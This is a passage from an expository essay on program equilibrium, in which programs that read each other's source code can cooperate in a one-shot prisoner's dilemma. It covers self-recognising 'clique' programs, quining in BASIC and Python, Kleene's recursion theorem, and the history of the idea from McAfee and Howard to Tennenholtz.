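Programs that randomise or use MY INDEX add more equilibria. Let both players submit the same text. Write m₁ and m₂ for the probabilities that Anna's and Ben's copies cooperate on a match, and x₁ and x₂ for the probabilities that they cooperate on a mismatch. Anna gets 1 + 2m₂ − m₁. If she switches to a text that defects, she gets 1 + 2x₂. The same holds for Ben with the numbers swapped, so the pair is an equilibrium exactly when

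2m₂ − m₁ ≥ 2x₂ and 2m₁ − m₂ ≥ 2x₁.

The clique program has m₁ = m₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ = 0, which more than satisfies both conditions, so it could be more lenient. If it cooperated on a mismatch with probability x, two copies would still be an equilibrium as long as x is at most one half. In general, x can be at most (R − P)/(T − P). The temptation payoff T now matters because a deviating player has some chance of getting it. If T were 100, the program could cooperate on a mismatch at most one time in 99.

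The conditions also allow unequal results. In the earlier example with MY INDEX, Anna got 1 and Ben 2.5, but Ben's program tossed its coin whatever she submitted, so she could gain by switching. If the text instead makes both copies defect on a mismatch, Anna still gets 1 but can no longer gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. It is not strict, because she would also get 1 by switching to DO(0,1). No equilibrium gives either player more than 2.5, because the other would then get less than 1 and would do better by defecting.

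*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* contains a similar example with the same payoff table. One player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time, for payoffs of 4/3 and 7/3. The paper also proves that in any two-player game, a signal that takes only the values 0 and 1 is enough to support every outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold them to, which is P in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether two texts match is a signal of this kind.

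The researchers find the unequal outcomes odd for cooperation based on similarity, and they give conditions that rule them out. These include that the game is symmetric and that two policies never look more alike than exact copies do. Under these conditions, if there is a best equilibrium, meaning one that no other outcome improves on for both players, it gives both the same payoff. The proof uses the fact that a player who gets less than the other can gain by submitting the other's policy.

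Copying doesn't help Anna in the example with MY INDEX, because she and Ben have already submitted the same text, which treats player 1 and player 2 differently. Without MY INDEX, two matching copies must cooperate with the same probability m, so each player gets 1 + m. If the programs defect when their texts differ, every m from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. The payoffs range from 1 each, when the copies always defect, to 2 each, when both players submit the clique program.

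## How can a program recognise its own text?

The clique program compares another program's text with its own, so it needs a way to get its own text. It cannot store a full copy, because it would then consist of the copy plus the instructions that use it, which is longer than the program itself. If the program has L characters and 50 of them are instructions, L would have to equal L + 50. The copy would also have to contain a copy, which would contain another, and so on.

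### Names for the submitted texts

In the 2004 language, the computer supplies each player's program text under a name such as P1. That name is two characters long however long player 1's program is, so the program can refer to its own text without containing a full copy of it.

The choice of names matters, though. Tennenholtz first describes the rule informally as "if my-program=the-other-player-program", which reads the same whoever submits it. But his formal language has no name for "the other player's program". Suppose that Anna, as player 1, and Ben, as player 2, each write the rule from their own point of view:

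```
Anna:  IF MY PROGRAM = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1);
Ben:   IF MY PROGRAM = P1 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1);
```

Both mean the same thing, but the texts differ in one character. Both conditions fail, both programs defect, and each player gets 1.

Ben can't fix this by submitting Anna's text. In his copy, MY PROGRAM and P2 both stand for his own program, so the condition compares a text with itself and always holds. Both programs now cooperate, but Ben's would cooperate with any program. Anna can get 3 by submitting DO(0,1) instead, so this is not an equilibrium.

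The condition P1 = P2 works because it is written the same way in both programs and always compares Anna's text with Ben's. A program can also compare MY PROGRAM with both P1 and P2. One comparison always succeeds because it matches the program against itself, and the other checks whether the other player's program is the same. For games with more than two players, Tennenholtz's program compares MY PROGRAM with each of the other texts, using MY INDEX to skip its own.

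If the computer supplied only the opponent's text, no program in this language could recognise its copy, because the language cannot store or build text. In a richer language, a program can rebuild its own text from a shorter piece that it stores, a technique called quining.

### Howard's algorithm in English

In the tournament that Howard imagined, a program receives its opponent's text as data and nothing else. He first showed in plain English how an algorithm can recognise itself under these conditions. His algorithm consists of some instructions, followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. Given a proposed algorithm to examine, one does the following:

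1. Check that it begins with the text that stands in quotation marks at the end of these instructions.
2. Check that the rest of it is a copy of that beginning, in quotation marks.
3. If it passes both checks, declare it the same algorithm. Otherwise declare it different.

The quotation contains only the instructions, so it doesn't have to contain a copy of itself. If the instructions have n characters, the whole algorithm has 2n, plus two quotation marks. The quoted text describes both halves because the algorithm uses it twice, once without quotation marks and once with them.

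The second check stops Ben from exploiting Anna by submitting the same instructions with different text in the quotation. If the programs made only the first check, Anna's would find the right beginning and cooperate. Ben's would look for the different text at the beginning of Anna's program, fail to find it and defect.

### The BASIC program

Howard's appendix carries out the same idea in 37 numbered lines of BASIC, a simple programming language:

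| Lines | Content |
|---|---|
| 10 to 180 | 18 lines of instructions that make the comparison |
| 190 to 360 | the same 18 lines, each with the word DATA in front |
| 370 | END |

A computer running BASIC stores the DATA lines as a list of texts instead of executing them, and each READ command fetches the next one. Howard's program reads the opponent's listing one line at a time, builds the line that should be there, and compares the two.

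The program goes through its list twice, starting each time with the text `linenum = 0`. On the first pass, it puts a line number before each text, so the opponent's listing must begin with `10 linenum = 0` to match. This continues to line 180, and then the command RESTORE returns the program to the top of the list. On the second pass, it puts both a line number and the word DATA before each text, so the next line must be `190 DATA linenum = 0`. After line 360, the next line must be `370 END`.

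The program prints "Different Program" and stops at the first difference it finds. If it finds none, it prints "Same Program". To play the prisoner's dilemma, it would defect in the first case and cooperate in the second.

Howard treats stored data as part of a program if the program uses it. If a program used a record of earlier games, the record would be part of its text, so the program would no longer match a copy with a different record.

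Programs can also try to recognise each other by their behaviour. Howard mentions one that J. Graaskamp entered in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It tried to identify its twin from the first 56 moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so a program can use only the text.

### A version in Python

In the modern language Python, a clique program can fit on one line. Suppose that every submitted program is a single line, and that the command `input()` fetches the opponent's:

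```
s = 's = %r; me = s %% s; print("C" if input() == me else "D")'; me = s % s; print("C" if input() == me else "D")
```

The first command stores a text of 57 characters under the name `s`. This text is a template for the whole program, with the marker `%r` where the stored text should go. The second command, `me = s % s`, fills in the template with the template itself. Python replaces `%r` with the stored text in quotation marks and turns `%%` into `%`. The result is the program's exact text, 113 characters long. The third command compares it with the opponent's text and prints C for cooperate or D for defect.

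Suppose Anna and Ben both submit this line.

1. Anna's program stores the template and builds the 113 characters.
2. It fetches Ben's text, which consists of the same 113 characters.
3. The comparison succeeds, and the program prints C.

Ben's program goes through the same steps, and each player gets 2.

Suppose Ben submits `print("D")` instead. Anna's program builds the same 113 characters as before, because that step doesn't depend on Ben. Ben's text begins with a "p" and hers with an "s", so the comparison fails, her program prints D, and each player gets 1.

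Ben might also try changing a single letter. If he replaces the "C" outside the quotation with a "D", his program always defects, even though its stored template is the same as Anna's. But Anna's program compares the whole text and finds a difference at the 85th character, so it also prints D, and Ben again gets 1.

A harmless-looking change outside the quotation can be worse for Ben. If he adds a space there but leaves the template alone, his program still works, but it rebuilds Anna's text instead of its own. It therefore cooperates with Anna's program, which defects against it, and Ben gets 0. His program also defects against its own copy. If he wants to keep the extra space and have the program recognise itself, he has to add the space to the template as well.

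If we change the last command to `print(me)` in both the program and the template, the program prints its own text. Such a program is called a quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter introduced in 1979 after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied indirect self-reference. By convention, a quine may not open the file that contains it. The names in Tennenholtz's language give a program this kind of direct access to its own text.

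### Kleene's recursion theorem

The Python line relies on features of Python, and Howard's program on features of BASIC, but a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that neither depends on a lucky choice of language. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) recounts that Kleene stated the theorem without drawing attention to it and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short note. When students asked how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with one of the assumptions.

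To state the theorem, number all the programs, and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. Take any computable function f with two inputs. The theorem guarantees that there is a number e such that

φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

If one side has no value because the computation never ends, neither does the other. The function f on the right receives the number e as an input, while program e on the left receives only x and gives the same result. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own text, and some program without that access will do the same thing.

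For the clique program, let f(e, x) be "cooperate" if x = e and "defect" otherwise. This function is computable because a computer only has to compare two numbers. The theorem then gives a program e that cooperates when its input is e and defects on every other input.

The proof requires two things of the language. Every computable function must have a program, and there must be a mechanical way to fix one of a program's inputs in advance. Write S(a, y) for the number of the program that one gets from program a by fixing its first input as y. Then:

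1. Let a be the number of a program that, given t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x). There is such a program because f and S are both computable.
2. Let e = S(a, a), which is program a with its own number as its fixed first input.
3. On input x, program e does what program a does on a and x. It therefore computes f(S(a, a), x), which is f(e, x).

The second step corresponds to `s % s` in the Python line, which inserts the template into its own gap. *The Recursion Theorem*, an online lesson on computability, states the result for texts, without numbering the programs.

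In a general-purpose language, assuming that programs have their own text therefore gives them no new abilities. Oesterheld makes this assumption, as do Cooper and colleagues. The theorem also covers other uses of that text, such as passing it to a simulation. But it doesn't give a program its opponent's text, so the model has to assume that someone supplies it, and this is the model's unusual assumption.

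In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), Nakayama applies the theorem to Howard's program. In his setting, each program receives its opponent's number but not its own. He calls program x a self-recognising player if φₓ(y) is cooperation when y = x and defection otherwise. He proves that such a player exists, as a special case of a result about programs that also recognise certain close relatives.

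He also shows that if x is a self-recognising player, any other program z that computes the same function cooperates with x, even though x defects against it. This is because z, like x, cooperates only when its input is the number x. For the same reason, z defects against its own copy. Ben's program with the extra space outside the quotation is an example of z.

The diagonal lemma is a similar result for logical formulas. Kurt Gödel used a form of it in 1931 to prove his incompleteness theorems. Each formula is given a code number, called its Gödel number. The lemma says that for any property expressible in a sufficiently strong theory of arithmetic, there is a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "my own Gödel number has this property".

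LaVictoire and colleagues use the lemma because they sometimes treat players as formulas instead of programs. Each such formula has one free variable, which stands for the opponent's Gödel number. The player cooperates if the formula is true for that number and defects if it is false. The clique program becomes a formula that is true only of its own Gödel number. They use "quining" informally for both the lemma and Kleene's theorem.

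### Comparing texts and running them

Since a program has its opponent's text, it could also run that text, with its own text as the input, to see what the opponent will do and then choose the best response. Howard considers this approach first.

If Anna and Ben both submit a program that simulates its opponent, each run has to wait for another run inside it to finish, without end. Tennenholtz's restricted language rules out this infinite regress. Giving each program access to its own text doesn't prevent the regress, because the program passes that text to the simulated opponent as input.

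Howard therefore requires each program to answer within a certain time or number of steps. He also describes programs that simulate the opponent for at most N steps. If the opponent hasn't finished by then, the program defects. Otherwise, it copies the opponent's action.

Limiting the number of simulated steps ends the regress, but two programs that do this don't cooperate. Simulating N steps takes at least N steps, and choosing an action takes at least one more. If both programs have the same limit, neither finishes simulating the other, so both defect. If Ben's program has a higher limit, it may finish simulating Anna's, but Anna's defects when it reaches its own limit, and Ben's copies that action.

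The programs could instead cooperate when time runs out. Two copies would then cooperate, but Ben could submit a program that counts past N before it defects. Anna's program would run out of time and cooperate, and Ben would get 3. Howard also notes that another program with a larger N could forecast the moves of any such program, so no program can forecast all the others. Later programs avoid the regress by ending their simulations at random or by searching for proofs about the opponent.

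The clique program reads its opponent's text without running it, so no infinite regress arises. Comparing two texts of 113 characters takes at most 113 steps, one for each character. If the texts differ in length, the program can reject its opponent's as soon as one text ends. The comparison takes no longer if the opponent's program would run for a million years or never stop.

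## Who had the idea before 2004, and what did Tennenholtz add?

At least three people described the clique program before Tennenholtz did: Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists their works and Tennenholtz's as sources for it. The four writers arrived at the program while working on different problems. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also extended the idea to games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

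### McAfee's unpublished paper

McAfee, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, wrote *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* in 1984. Logicians call something effectively computable if a mechanical, step-by-step procedure can work it out. The paper was still unpublished four years later, when Howard came across it as his own article was about to go to print. He added a closing note saying that McAfee had independently shown that a program can recognise itself and that this applies to the prisoner's dilemma.

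In his 2022 note on compatible programs, Oesterheld likewise names McAfee and Howard as the first to show that programs with access to each other's code can cooperate. He adds that McAfee discussed programs that reproduce their own text. Neither Howard nor Oesterheld describes McAfee's proof or says which economic decisions McAfee had in mind.

### Howard and the argument from similarity

Howard, at the London School of Economics, wanted to make sense of an unusual argument for cooperating, though he accepted that the case for defecting was strong.

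Anatol Rapoport put forward the opposing argument in 1966. It starts from game theory's usual assumption that both players are completely rational and know everything about the situation. Anna can then reason that Ben is very similar to her and faces the same problem, so he will reach the same conclusion she does. They will each get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she should cooperate.

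Rapoport didn't press the argument strongly, but Lawrence Davis discussed it in 1977 and Douglas Hofstadter made a similar case in 1983. The argument is strange because Anna seems to choose her action in order to settle Ben's, though she can't affect it. Howard compares her to a Calvinist who believes that God has already decided whom to save, and who avoids sin in order to have been saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that Anna can't affect Ben's action and does better by defecting whatever he does.

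Howard used imaginary programs in place of people to avoid questions about free will and backwards causation. He had also used imaginary programs in 1975, to clarify a problem about statistical inference. Using them here let him drop the assumption that the players are rational, which he thought was part of the problem. Saying that players know each other to be rational means little until rational play is defined. He thought game theory had defined it for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but not for games like the prisoner's dilemma.

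In its place he put an idea of the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. The number encodes a player's entire program. A forehead is a good place for it, because Anna can read Ben's number but not her own. (This is why Howard's program had to rebuild its own text.)

Howard also had Robert Axelrod's tournaments in mind, where programs played the same opponents many times and could remember how each had behaved. Howard's players can identify the type of program they are facing but can't recognise an individual they have met before, which brings the model closer to a one-shot game.

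When the players are programs, comparing their texts can test Rapoport's premise that Ben is similar to Anna. Similarity alone doesn't produce cooperation, since two copies of "always defect" are identical and both defect. The clique program compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates only if they match.

Howard concluded that the prisoner's dilemma has a solution in this model, and that it is "very reminiscent" of Rapoport's argument. The comparison seems fair, but the model supports less than Rapoport's argument claims. Rapoport's Anna only believes that Ben thinks as she does, and if she is wrong, she cooperates alone and gets 0. The clique program avoids this risk because it cooperates only with its copy. Binmore, whose forehead idea made the model possible, also opposed Rapoport's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an extended rebuttal that he published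 in 1994.

### Rubinstein's machine game

Most work on bounded rationality deals with players for whom thinking takes effort. In a chapter of *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) asks whether players would still face limits if thinking took no effort, since there are things that no machine can compute. He borrows Binmore's idea of players whose descriptions are written on their foreheads. Each player is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads the other machine's description and outputs an action. If a machine never outputs a valid action, its player takes a default action.

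Rubinstein first looks for a "rational" machine, one whose action is a best reply to the other machine's action whichever machine it meets. In the prisoner's dilemma, a machine that always defects will do. In other games the answer can depend on the default actions. One of his examples is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing:

| | Ben: a | Ben: b |
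|---|---|---|
| **Anna: a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna: b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If b is the default action for both players, Anna can use a machine that simulates Ben's machine playing against hers and copies the result. If the simulation never ends, Ben's machine never outputs an action either, so both players take the default b, and Anna has still made a best reply.

Rubinstein also gives a game in which Anna has no such machine. For any machine she picks, Ben has one that computes her action and then takes the action that makes hers a mistake. Rubinstein doubts that this kind of impossibility matters much for bounded rationality, and thinks limits on time and machine size raise more interesting difficulties.

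The clique program comes in when Rubinstein turns from rational actions to rational choices of machine. He compares three reasons that a player might give for cooperating:

- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does." This is not an algorithm, and it settles nothing when both players adopt it.
- "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect." This requires each player to know the other's intentions, which depend in turn on the player's own action.
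- "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me." Rubinstein finds nothing illogical in this, because a machine that recognises itself can carry it out.

He then defines a "machine game", in which each player chooses a machine. This is the same as the program game, and it has an equilibrium in which both players choose self-recognising machines and the machines cooperate.

The same idea works in any two-player game for outcomes that Rubinstein calls enforceable. An outcome is enforceable if each player has a punishing action that would leave the other no better off than in that outcome, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both enforceable, because either player can hold the other to 1 by defecting. The outcome in which Anna cooperates alone is not enforceable, because she gets 0 there and Ben can't stop her from getting 1.

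Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game. Rubinstein leaves the proof to the reader, but the main step is an exercise at the end of the chapter. The exercise is to construct two machines that each take one action when they meet each other and another when they meet anything else. The two machines need not be copies of each other. In his bibliographic notes, Rubinstein writes that the self-recognising machine follows Howard, and he also cites McAfee.

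### Which Howard does the 2004 paper mean?

Tennenholtz cites sixteen works, including von Neumann's report on the EDVAC and a 1986 article by Rubinstein on simple machines that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He does not cite Rubinstein's 1998 book, J. V. Howard's article or McAfee's paper. He does mention that "Howard and Danielson" discussed conditional moves, and refers readers in a footnote to an encyclopedia entry on the prisoner's dilemma.

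It would be natural to take this Howard for the author of MIRROR. But in the August 2003 version of the entry, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the section in question discusses Nigel Howard, a different person, who published a theory of "metagames" in 1971. (Rapoport came to prefer that theory to his own argument from similarity.)

Nigel Howard wanted to let players adopt rules such as "do what the other does" without the contradictions that arise when both do so. He therefore put the rules on different levels. Ben, on the lower level, picks one of four rules for responding to Anna's action: always cooperate, always defect, copy her, or do the opposite. Anna, one level up, picks a response to each of Ben's four rules, which gives her sixteen strategies.

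Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Ben's rule is to copy Anna. Anna cooperates if he has chosen that rule and defects otherwise. If Ben changes his rule, Anna defects and he gets at most 1. If Anna defects against the copying rule, Ben defects too, and she gets 1 instead of 2.

As with the clique program, Anna's cooperation depends on Ben's rule and not directly on his action. But metagames don't explain how the players decide who is on which level, or why anyone should expect a player to carry out an announced intention that the player would do better to ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises both questions. Tennenholtz's model has no levels, because both players submit texts in the same language and each text can refer to the other. The players also can't go back on their rules, because the computer runs whatever they have submitted.

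Peter Danielson's work is closer to program equilibrium. He treats players as programs that can read and run one another, and looks for programs that do well against a variety of opponents. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such programs can get stuck in endless loops. A later version of the entry adds that J. V. Howard had discussed this approach before Danielson, so a reader who looks up Tennenholtz's reference in that version will find Howard's 1988 article cited there.

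### Theorem 2

Beyond the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz asks which payoffs players can reach in a program equilibrium of any game with any number of players. The answer depends on each player's threat point,

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the mixed strategies of everyone except player i. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i, given that player i makes the best reply.

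Theorem 2 states that a program equilibrium can produce a combination of payoffs exactly when the players could reach it with independent mixed strategies and it gives each player at least their threat point. All players submit the same text, which assigns each player a part and lists the strategies the others will use to punish that player for deviating. Each copy uses MY INDEX to find its part, and plays it if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other copies punish that player, who then gets no more than the threat point and so gains nothing by deviating.

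With three players, the text stores three parts and six punishments, since each player has two others to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation as the part and defection as the punishment, the program behaves like the clique program. If two players deviate at once, the remaining copies punish only the one with the lower number. This doesn't affect the theorem, because an equilibrium has to withstand deviations by only one player at a time.

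The paper's proof shows that these payoffs can arise but does not explain why no others can. No others can because programs in the 2004 language respond only to whether texts match. A player can therefore always submit a text that matches nobody else's and plays the best reply to what the others then do, which earns at least the threat point.

The theorem resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, which are so named because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it. Unlike players in a repeated game, programs don't need later rounds to punish a deviation.

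The word "independent" matters in the Battle of the Sexes. If Anna and Ben tossed one shared coin and both played a on heads and b on tails, each would expect 1.5. With separate coins they sometimes fail to match, and their highest equal payoff is ¾ each, which they get by each choosing a or b with equal probability. Theorem 2 covers this outcome, since ¾ is above each player's threat point of ⅔, but it does not cover the shared coin.

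The theorem has been hard to prove using programs that tolerate differences between texts. Oesterheld wrote that, as of 2022, none of the main approaches using such programs was enough to prove it for all games with more than two players.

### An old result and a new definition

Later authors disagree about how to credit the 2004 paper. Oesterheld writes that McAfee and Howard first showed that programs could cooperate in this way, and that Rubinstein and Tennenholtz showed it "again". Critch writes that Tennenholtz first defined program equilibria. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge also credit him with introducing the concept, which they rank among the most ingenious applications of computer science to game theory.

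Oesterheld is right about Theorem 1. Howard had the same program, the same game and the same comparison of payoffs sixteen years earlier. He presented the result as a claim about populations, in which a few invading programs would do badly, rather than as a Nash equilibrium between two players. But the step from one to the other is short, and Rubinstein had taken it by 1998. Nothing in the 2004 paper suggests that Tennenholtz knew of this earlier work, so he probably found the result independently, as McAfee and Howard had.

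Critch's version is harder to defend if it means that nobody had applied Nash's condition to a choice of programs before 2004, because Rubinstein had already done so in his machine game. Oesterheld accordingly credits the concept of program games to both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz still added something substantial. His definition covers any number of players and lets programs randomise. He also proves the general theorem, whereas Rubinstein states a version for two players and fixed actions and leaves the proof as an exercise.

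Tennenholtz also made the idea much easier to use. McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein all had to show that a program can recognise itself. In the 2004 language, the computer supplies the programs' texts, so a reader can check the proof without knowing any computability theory.

### Later names

Tennenholtz named the equilibrium but not the program that cooperates only with its copy. The name CliqueBot comes from a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, which grew out of a 2013 workshop in Berkeley and cites McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz. Oesterheld calls the program "Cooperate with Copies".

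The study of games between players who can read each other's code is now often called "open-source game theory", after open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Critch, Dennis and Russell used the phrase in the subtitle of their 2022 paper, *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, and Critch had already used it in a title in 2019. The phrase is broader than "program equilibrium" because it refers to a kind of game, while "program equilibrium" refers to a solution to such a game.

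## How does this depart from standard game theory, and is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

When Anna and Ben submit programs, the underlying disk-sharing game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because the four payoffs and their order are the same. The program game built on it is not a prisoner's dilemma, because Ben's action no longer has to stay fixed when Anna changes her choice. Only his program stays fixed, and it can read her program and act differently in response.

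### Where the dominance argument fails

The argument for defection is that Anna gets more by defecting whether Ben cooperates (3 against 2) or defects (1 against 0). Both comparisons still hold in the program game. But to conclude that she should defect, Anna also has to assume that her choice doesn't affect what Ben does. That assumption is true in the base game, where Ben's action can't depend on hers.

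It no longer holds if Ben has submitted the clique program. Anna can't weigh 3 against 2, because no program she could submit gets her 3. She gets 2 if she copies his text, 1 if she submits a different text that defects, and 0 if she submits a different text that cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues note that in this sense a player's choice can affect what the opponent does.

In the 2004 language, DO(0,1), which always defects, still strictly dominates DO(1,0), which always cooperates. If Ben submits one of these two texts, his action doesn't depend on Anna's program. If he submits any other text, it matches neither of them, so his program acts the same way against both. DO(0,1) therefore always earns Anna 1 more than DO(1,0). In a richer language, DO(0,1) no longer dominates DO(1,0), because Ben could submit a program that cooperates only with the text DO(1,0). Against that program, Anna gets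 2 from DO(1,0) and 1 from DO(0,1).

The rest is ordinary game theory. Anna cares only about her own payoff, and the equilibrium test still changes one player's choice at a time. The computer reads her text before Ben's program acts, so her choice causally influences his action. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether a player should treat her own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, a dispute in decision theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

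### "This is a different game"

Tennenholtz openly replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a different game, defining a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. One can object that this doesn't solve the original dilemma. Theorem 1 gives a player who has only the two original actions no reason to cooperate.

But adding conditional choices to a prisoner's dilemma doesn't always remove the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "dominance PD", in which each player has a dominant move and these moves lead to the worse outcome, from an "equilibrium PD", in which the worse outcome is the only equilibrium. In Hume's example of two farmers, if the second farmer can choose to always help, never help, copy the first farmer, or do the opposite, neither farmer has a strictly dominant choice, yet the only equilibrium is still the one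 in which nobody helps. The program game is different because mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

If Anna and Ben choose only between the clique program and "always defect", each gets 2 when both choose the clique program and 1 in the other three cases. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, attributes the same payoff table to the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier's players choose between two dispositions, one that cooperates only with players who share it and one that always defects.

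The table resembles the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Here, though, a player who is alone in submitting the clique program still gets 1, the same as from always defecting. The players are no longer tempted to defect, but to cooperate they have to submit the same text.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell reply to the objection. In a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, each player ends up with a satisfactory model of the other, so the players must already be somewhat transparent to each other. The three ask why players could not often get better outcomes by using the same transparency to reveal programs or commitments.

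This is a good point about games such as the Battle of the Sexes, where Anna's best action depends on what Ben will do. It has less force in the prisoner's dilemma, because Anna can decide to defect without knowing anything about Ben. That game doesn't include a means of inspection, so the objection is correct that adding one is a change.

### How other routes to cooperation compare

Tennenholtz compares his idea with several areas of older research and finds most of the similarities superficial. He considers the similarity between Theorem 2 and the folk theorems for repeated games more significant.

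Repetition can still do something that his programs can't. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, use this game as an example:

| | Ben fights | Ben relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Anna relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

In a repeated game, Anna and Ben can average 5 each by taking turns fighting, which isn't possible in a single round. If they toss separate coins, as Theorem 2 requires, and each fights with probability p, each expects 10p − 8p², which is at most 3.125 (at p = 5/8). Kalai and colleagues reach 5 in a single round by letting players choose at random among commitment devices, so that the two choices together work like a shared coin toss.

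A legal contract is also a pair of conditional commitments in their account, since each party promises to honour it if the other does. If Anna and Ben could sign an enforceable contract to open their disks, they would get 2 each if both signed and 1 each otherwise, as with the clique program. But a contract is a joint document that names the actions, and a court has to enforce it. Anna and Ben submit their programs separately, and if Ben submits a different program from Anna's, he breaks no promise but fails to meet the condition for her cooperation.

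Conditional commitments need careful wording. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of selling prices satisfies both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. If each shop instead promises to charge $50 less than the other's advertised price, both charge $450. This promise depends on the text of the other shop's advertisement rather than on the price that shop ends up charging. The clique program avoids circularity in the same way, by checking the other program's text rather than its action.

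A mediator who only gives advice can't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that everyone knows, then privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring their recommendation while the others follow theirs.

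Suppose the mediator sometimes recommends cooperation to Anna. Let r be the probability that Ben's recommendation is also to cooperate, given that hers is.

- If she follows the recommendation, she expects 2r.
- If she defects instead, she expects 3r + (1 − r), which is 1 + 2r.

She gains 1 by defecting, whatever r is. With general payoffs she gains r(T − R) + (1 − r)(P − S), which is positive because T > R and P > S. So no correlated equilibrium can include a recommendation to cooperate, and the same reasoning excludes any strictly dominated action in any game.

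Tennenholtz compares program equilibrium with communication equilibrium, in which the players can also send messages to the mediator before receiving their recommendations. Messages don't help here, because once Anna has her recommendation, Ben's action doesn't depend on whether she follows it, so she still does better by defecting. Tennenholtz mentions that the computer in his model could be called a mediator, but it runs programs that choose the actions instead of recommending actions to the players. One program can respond to the text that determines the other's choice.

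He also mentions work by Abraham Neyman, Rubinstein and others on finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. These machines play the repeated prisoner's dilemma by responding to each other's past actions, and they can make cooperation possible even when everyone knows which round is the last.

Suppose a game lasts 100 rounds and no machine may have more than 99 states. Ben's machine cooperates until Anna's defects, and defects from then on. If Anna's machine first defects in round 99, she gets 3 and then 1, the same total as the 2 and 2 she would get by cooperating. Defecting earlier lowers her total. She gains only if she first defects in round 100, but a machine needs 100 states to count that far. The memory limit therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium by ruling out the only profitable deviation. In the program game, by contrast, Anna can submit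 any program, but none gets her more than a copy of Ben's.

### Who guarantees that the text shown is the text run?

The clique program relies on the computer to run the same text for Ben that it shows to Anna's program. If Ben could show the clique program but run DO(0,1), Anna's program would find a match and cooperate, and he would get 3.

Even an imperfect check may deter him. Suppose he escapes detection with probability e, and the computer treats his text as different from Anna's if it catches him. He then gains by cheating only if e is greater than one half. This is the same limit as for a clique program that sometimes cooperates on a mismatch, and both limits fall as T rises.

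Tennenholtz builds the guarantee into his model by having one computer hold both texts, compare them and run them. The computer does less than a court would, since it doesn't have to interpret an agreement or identify which action counts as cooperating. In the example with the shops, Kalai and colleagues give a similar job to the newspaper, which checks that the advertisements lead to definite prices. But the base game has no such guarantor, so anyone applying the model has to supply one.

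People can't offer each other this kind of guarantee. Gauthier thought a rational person would become a conditional cooperator and let others see it, and the economist Robert Frank suggested that people's faces reliably reveal their dispositions. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls this idea the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and points out that newspapers are full of reports of successful deceit.

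Biologists have considered a similar problem, the "green-beard effect". A gene might give its carriers a green beard and also make them help anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the helpfulness would then receive help and give none. Howard observes that his self-recognising program is safe from such mutants because the label is the program itself. Ben can't keep the text and change the behaviour, as long as the computer runs the text it shows.

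### Are two identical programs one player?

Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual and so aren't really playing a game. He replied that a program need not compare whole texts. It could find the subroutine (a self-contained piece of code) that its opponent uses for the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine is identical to its own. The programs could differ in everything else, and could even keep records of earlier games as long as they didn't consult those records in this one. Howard likened such programs to twins, who are separate individuals despite what they share.

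This reply makes the test harder, because each program must also work out which subroutine its opponent will use. Howard's two programs, which recognise each other but not their own copies, avoid this difficulty and are clearly not one individual.

He also distinguishes his result from cooperation among relatives. Relatives share genes, and adding the two players' payoffs represents the interest of a shared gene. Each player then gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperation is the dominant action and there is no dilemma. Anna and Ben have no such common interest. If Ben could defect without affecting what Anna's program does, he would gain and she would lose.

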